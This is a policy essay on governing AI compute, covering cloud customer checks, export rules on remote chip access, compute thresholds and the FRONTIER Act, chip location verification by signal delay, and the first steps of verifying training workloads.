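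A know-your-customer check begins when someone opens an account. The provider collects a name, an address and a means of payment, checks them against documents and, if the customer is a company, establishes who ultimately owns it. It then tracks how much computing power the account uses. Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they already know three of the four quantities in the hardware formula without looking at the customer's code or data. They don't know the utilisation, but assuming 100 percent gives an upper limit. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days can perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 7 × 10^25.

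When the upper limit passes the threshold, the provider asks the customer what the work is or notifies the government. The government can compare the notice with the developer's own declaration, and if there is no declaration, it knows which customer to ask. This would give a state office the independent figure it lacks under SB 53.

A customer can avoid being reported by dividing its work among several providers, none of which sees the total, or by renting through a shell company or a reseller. A company that trains on its own chips, as Google does, has no outside provider to report it. The check therefore mostly identifies developers, including foreign ones, that don't have their own data centres.

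In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep the records for two years after an account closed. A provider that learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but never issued a final rule.

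Export controls introduced a narrower duty in November 2026. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could apparently rent abroad the chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, then issued an interim rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

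Under the rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in, or owned from, China or another country under an American arms embargo. This measure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. BIS expects the supplier to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre withholds this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

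The duty also continues after the sale. An operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission, even for chips it installed years ago, and operators that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

This limit is very strict compared with the safety laws. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality and hardly at all on what the customer is training, apart from an exemption for systems that recommend products or content. An American company could rent a hundred times as many chips for the largest training run in history without triggering it. The rule is meant to keep compute from a rival, and a regulator would learn little from it about who is training frontier models.

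Its legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. Congress could settle the matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

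### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had given little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula, Llama also took less than a fifth as much compute to train. Its 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens come to 3.8 × 10^24.

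Part of her paper is now out of date. When she wrote it, no released model was known to have passed 10^26, and the American threshold looked as if it might apply to no one. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Her main argument has held up better, because developers have found several ways to improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute.

The most general problem with a fixed threshold is algorithmic progress. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models that the legislature would have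 wanted to cover. Meanwhile, growing budgets push an increasing number of ordinary models over the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

Distillation is a quicker route. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small open models on 800,000 examples produced mostly by its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. This final stage of training cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run costs. The expensive work was training R1, which does not obviously count toward the smaller model's total compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

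Developers have also moved compute from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the earlier and less capable model, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI getting more improvement for its money from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. If that estimate is right, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly rated GPT-4.5 as more capable. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with the next generation of models.

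Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to calculate. The model writes many attempts at each task and learns little from most of them, and the factor of six does not cover the computation used to write them. The hardware method works better here because it counts all the time the chips were busy. The American definitions include reinforcement learning in the total but not inference after release. Many models give better answers when they compute for longer, so two users of the same model can have systems of quite different ability with the same training total.

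### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) describe compute as a first filter that picks out the models deserving a closer look. Other evidence should then determine what the developer has to do. As a first filter, compute has an advantage over any test of the finished model because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, early enough for a government to ask questions.

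Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold obsolete, but it does less damage to compute thresholds in general. The developers with the most compute can use the new algorithms too, so the largest runs will probably still be the first to reach a new and dangerous ability. Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the field, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would still catch the largest runs, but it would miss models with older abilities as they became cheaper to train. If a model that can help to make a biological weapon is dangerous in 2026, it will still be dangerous in 2029, when many more people can afford to train one.

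Failing to cover a dangerous model is a more serious mistake for a compute threshold than covering a harmless one, because the government may not learn about the dangerous model until something goes wrong, while covering a harmless one only gives a large company some extra paperwork. The EU's rules allow both mistakes to be corrected, since a developer can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can add a smaller model. SB 53 instead relies on a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, which the legislature would then have to pass.

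Some critics would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that the law should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, and it includes failed experiments, reinforcement learning and distillation. A spending threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Revenue is a worse measure, because a test based on revenue alone would miss companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 but planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

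A trigger based on capability is closest to the underlying concern, but someone, usually the developer, has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Tests can also miss abilities that better prompting or extra tools bring out later. Capability is therefore more useful for deciding what a developer must do than for finding the developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bases obligations on compute and money. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. Its text contains no capability trigger, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement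 learning. It requires the developer to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which the model deceives its developer.

Two higher tiers depend on revenue and spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs must register, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. It must also report to the department on risks from the models it uses internally, normally every three months. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development costs must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards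 are adequate. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Unlike the state laws, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

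The tiers are sensible in outline, but their details leave gaps. The higher duties depend on both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. The department may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This keeps the rule from spreading to ordinary models, but leaves the government without a remedy if algorithmic progress makes models below the threshold dangerous. Companies must list their owners, addresses and contacts when they register, but they don't have to disclose training compute there or in the release report. They would therefore still have to classify themselves, much as in California.

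The FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for those who use AI, and their protections for children. The bar on incident-reporting rules applies to any AI model, however small, so a state could not require incident reports on a model below 10^26 operations even though the federal duty would not cover it.

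Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers need one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. The three frontier laws apply to a handful of companies and closely resemble one another, so complying with all of them is probably a modest burden.

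In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called an earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it worse than nothing as written. That draft would have displaced state rules on model development for three years. The July bill would displace fewer state rules, but with no end date. If Congress passed it and then neglected to update it, the states, which have so far legislated first in this field, could not fill the gap.

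Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep laws that offer more protection. Lau and colleagues cite a report in Politico that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This could be hard to judge if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but from fewer companies.

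Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will have less need for a compromise when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

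## Checking where AI chips are

Customer checks show who bought or rented a chip, but not where it went afterwards. The owner can resell it or send it across a border while the export papers still name the first buyer. Location verification means checking that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. The United States wants it mainly to enforce its export controls, but a treaty body would need much the same information to keep count of each country's chips.

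### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody knows how many advanced chips smugglers have taken into China. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, cites Epoch AI's estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even the lower figure is enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each small enough that a state might be able to hide it. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, which would be about 10 percent of China's computing capacity for training, or as much as 40 percent on higher estimates.

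Investigators who work from trade records can document far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, it counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so the real trade could be much larger. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a purchase in Singapore does not prove that the chips went on to China.

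Nvidia calls the diversion of its chips insignificant. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", but didn't explain what it was a percentage of. Court cases are a poor basis for an upper limit because they cover only the smugglers prosecutors caught. One case alone, in which a New York broker pleaded guilty, involved $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

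The same article reports more direct evidence. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. It could find them because their operators had left monitoring software open to the public. They included 32 B300s, a recent model that needs an American licence for export to China. Lava cautioned that an internet address does not prove where a chip is, since an operator elsewhere can route its traffic through China, and that its finding did not establish any violation.

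### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip's internet address is easy to fake, so the usual proposal for checking its location relies on the time its signals take to travel, which is much harder to fake. The chip stores a secret key. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number from a known location. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot prepare an answer in advance or replay an old one. Engineers use the term "attestation" for a signed statement like this, which a chip produces as evidence of its identity or software.

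Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. If the owner has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and a server there receives a reply in that time, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km away. A reply from Hong Kong would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer to the server than 500 km, because cables take detours and every router on the way adds some delay.

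The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond this takes adds 100 km to the maximum distance. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring the network delay separately with an ordinary ping, a short message that needs no signature. According to the post, signing should take either less than a millisecond or a roughly constant time, which the verifier could subtract. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

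A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If the server in Kuala Lumpur waits 40 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a radius that covers all of Malaysia and much of China. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest operator can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but cannot prove that it is somewhere else.

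Timing a chip's replies is still useful if the owner has to prove where the chip is. A chip in Malaysia can usually reply quickly enough to confirm its location, while one smuggled to Shenzhen cannot, so inspectors can concentrate on the chips that fail the test. The method works less well close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to show that a chip is not in China.

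### Accuracy and ways to cheat

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on real chips, in which the method placed an Nvidia B200 within 79 km and an older V100 within 298 km. The results differed because the landmark servers were close together around the B200 and further away from the V100. Either result would be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but 298 km would not be precise enough to show that a chip in Hanoi was outside China. More landmark servers near the borders that smugglers use would help, and they are cheap compared with the chips.

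Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have also demonstrated a version of location verification on H100s. Google already tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google owns those chips, so it does not have to deal with an owner who wants to deceive it.

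Placing a relay near the landmark would not help a smuggler, because the relay would have to forward the random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was far away. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which could then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

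A verifier who assumes the delays usual on the public internet will think that a chip on a fast private line is closer than it is. Using the physical limit on signal speed avoids this mistake but enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. The limit depends on the medium, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through ordinary fibre. To rule out any deception that relies on faster signals, a verifier would have to treat a 5-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 750 km, rather than 500 km. An adversary who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements directly.

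The check can be worthwhile even if all of these tricks are possible. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good answer for the large clusters that matter most for frontier training, but the number of chips would offer much less protection if a smuggler found a flaw that worked on every chip of one model.

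Signal delay also cannot be used to locate a chip that is still in a box or a warehouse. A smuggler who diverts a shipment before installation avoids the test, and the verifier learns only that some chips have not reported. Someone must therefore keep a list of the chips that should report.

### Registries, declarations and inspections

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the alternatives, covering methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Scher and Thiergart had been less optimistic about signal delay. They allowed two to four years for it and rated its precision as relatively low, although they were writing about agreements between states, which can cheat more skilfully than a reseller.

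| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
| Video inspections | Medium | The operator can stage the scene or generate false video |
| On-site inspections | High | Expensive and intrusive, and the operator can show dummies |
| Requests to return randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a registry, secure storage and trained staff |
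| Signal delay | High | No information before the chip is installed and online |

The high rating for signal delay deserves some caution because Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the 2024 report that set out the idea, *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

A registry is a list of serial numbers with the owner and declared location of each chip. It does not detect anything by itself, but the other methods depend on it, because an inspector who finds 900 chips needs to know whether there should be 1,000. Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, who sell on to many small resellers around the world, and the list can go out of date with each sale. An American registry would also leave out the chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms make, so a treaty that limited each country's compute would need a list from every producer.

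With a registry, officials could ask to inspect particular chips. In the scheme Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check and return it. The deadline would leave little time to fetch a chip from another country. Operators are used to removing chips. In a study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year.

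A small sample can be enough to catch large-scale smuggling. If an owner has diverted a fraction f of its chips and an official asks for n of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 30 requests have about a 96 percent chance of revealing it. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, and officials would need about 300 requests to raise it to 95 percent. The same calculation applies to an inspector who reads serial numbers in a data centre.

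Companies can also declare in writing that they still have all their chips. These declarations take little effort, and they are credible when the company would face penalties for lying, as a large American cloud provider would. They provide almost no assurance when they come from a shell company that may not exist next year.

Inspectors can check chips in person, but smugglers may stage what they see. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check stickers for tampering.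 Delay checks work well alongside inspections because a signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a sticker.

They would use signal delay as a continuous first check, video as a periodic one, and visits for risky exports or chips that fail the other tests. This system could still miss anything undeclared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because it relied on visits to individual facilities. The agency now considers everything it knows about a state's nuclear capabilities.

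### The Chip Security Act

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would have required chipmakers to add location technology to their chips before exporting them. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House version, had planned to give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Later drafts gave the department more time and let it choose among several methods.

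The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), estimated that BIS would need about ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. In June the bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the House's version of the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

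Support grew that month. By 3 December, congressional leaders had approved attaching all three bills to the final defence package, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported. The last approval came from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. The package had not yet been published, and both chambers still had to pass it.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and President Trump would find it hard to veto one that funds his military plans. But the bill can change late in the process. In 2025, with White House backing, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the new measures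 up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

The last full text available is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills have changed little. It applies when a company exports or re-exports advanced data centre chips, or products containing them, or transfers them within a foreign country. Each chip or product must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another country of concern. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and chips already installed abroad appear to be exempt until someone moves or sells them.

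The Commerce Department can choose among four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware
- any other method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

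Requirements may differ between regions and companies. An American cloud provider might only have to sign a declaration, while a new reseller in Southeast Asia might have to verify its chips' location by measuring signal delay.

The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to issue final ones. If the bill became law in late December 2026, these deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. The department would then study improvements, with a first report due after two years. It could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing that study. Violations would carry the same penalties as other breaches of export law.

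The text leaves the department several ways to do very little. The department must require mechanisms only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations, so a July report that recommends little would limit the December rule. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it may also waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and two other conditions hold. Most importantly for signal delay, the final rule "may include" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, but it does not have to. Without that duty, a smuggler could evade the check by keeping the chip from responding.

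Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which could give a dishonest operator time to move things before the inspectors arrive. She says she has no legal experience, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by requiring unannounced visits. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, criticises the bill's ambiguous language and weak enforcement, and argues that it could harm the American chip industry without achieving its security aims.

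### Feasibility, backdoors and lost sales

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives assured him in private technical talks that the company could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's account of the interview. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so the public record of Nvidia's own software is better evidence.

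Reports of that software appeared in December 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program that reads data from their chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) does not list this feature for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

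The software was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia later required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status. On 30 November 2026, shortly before Huang appeared before Congress, the company announced that it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to some of these providers, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

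The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that tracking works against smugglers. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that "tens of millions" are in service in approved countries, so coverage would be about 1 percent or less. Nvidia has not published a timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, but a law could set both.

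The most serious technical objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that had built-in access for the government and that almost nobody adopted. The Center also argues that location checks are easy to fool and untested at scale. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, and Nvidia denies that they could.

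Supporters reply that measuring signal delay requires very little information. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a supporter named Burga says the check gives no access to the data on the chip and does not reveal what the customer is doing or exactly where the chip is. That is true of the basic exchange of a random number and a signature, but Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily the customer uses each chip. Monitoring software can also have security problems. Lava found the chips in China through a different Nvidia tool, which many operators had left exposed, and discovered that a flaw in the tool let attackers crash the monitoring. A narrow location check kept separate from performance monitoring would carry less risk.

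The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely. The bill's actual wording is weaker. It says that nothing in it may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs new hardware. The bill therefore does not order such measures, but it preserves whatever other powers the department has. Foreign buyers who worry about future American governments will probably notice this difference.

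The industry's commercial objection is that it could lose those buyers. A data centre operator in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may prefer a chip that does not report to an American company, and Huawei would be willing to sell one. Estimates of the lost sales are uncertain, and the loss would depend on how good the alternatives become. The bill tries to offset it by asking the department whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries under looser controls. Customers who cannot currently get a licence may prefer a traceable chip to having none.

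Support for the bill comes from more than one political camp. Dorsey (2026) wrote in support of it for the conservative Heritage Foundation, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that several companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in a letter. These companies would presumably gain business from the law.

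The direct cost of checking looks small. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signal delay was the cheapest option in the bill, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Infobae. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. For a million exported chips, the top server estimate works out to $12.50 per chip a year, and advanced AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Inspections cost more because people have to travel. These figures exclude the cost of following up on chips that fail to report, which may be considerable if many honest operators have slow connections or keep their systems offline.

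### What a chip's location leaves open

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely or what for, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia will pass a location check. BIS's remote-access rule and similar provisions in the AI Overwatch Act cover some of these rentals. Finding out what the chips are computing would require workload verification, which checks the computation itself.

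Under the Chip Security Act, the authorities would learn when a chip had stopped confirming its location. They could then investigate its last known owner or block further sales to that owner. But the Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip, so it would keep working wherever it had been taken. Rewards for people who report smuggling might help the authorities find it.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before going online. In 2025 he similarly suggested that chips without the proper export licence should not start up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* noted that this would be much harder to build than a location check. A working system would make stolen chips far less valuable. It would also give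 whoever issues the licences power over data centres around the world, which is close to the kill switch that the current bill's supporters have promised not to seek.

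## Checking what AI chips are used for

In workload verification, the operator of a data centre declares what its chips did, and a verifier, perhaps a regulator or an inspector from a rival state, checks that they did this and nothing else.

The verifier has to check what the chips are used for without seeing the operator's data, code or weights (a model's trained parameters), since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Confirming that the chips did no undeclared work is especially hard, because an operator can document every run it declares without proving that there were no others.

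An operator can truthfully declare a run that the rules forbid. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that the operator did what it declared from checking that its models, data and code obey the rules. The first check requires much the same machinery whatever the rules are, so states could start building it before they agree on any rules.

### Logging, recording and re-running

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a design on which much of the later research builds. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.) It has five steps:

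1. The chip logs samples. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of them. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies that piece to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, but the operator cannot later pass off different weights as the originals.
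2. The operator keeps a training record. This contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of the record.
3. The verifier inspects some chips. It picks them at random from a registry, checks their serial numbers, collects the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
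4. The two sides re-run parts of the training. The operator loads the real record into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. Software there confirms that the record matches the hashes, then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results.
5. The verifier applies the rules. The trusted cluster can add up the training compute, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

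If an operator that has broken the rules submits a true record, the record reveals the violation. A false record should fail the re-run, and without a record the operator cannot explain the hashes on its chips. Refusing to cooperate counts against the operator, as it would in a financial audit.

The re-run never matches the original exactly, because hardware noise makes two runs on the same data differ slightly. The verifier therefore has to accept a close match, and a forger can exploit this tolerance to some extent.

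### The sampling arithmetic

Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. As with randomly requested chips, if a share f of the segments is false, k checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^k chance of finding at least one. With 1 percent false, 300 checks again give about 95 percent. If one segment in a thousand is false, 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

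The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run. Three hundred segments are 3 percent of a run divided into 10,000 segments, but 0.3 percent of the same run divided into 100,000. Dividing a run more finely reduces the computation needed for the checks but requires more storage. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, and at two terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 20 petabytes. He expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

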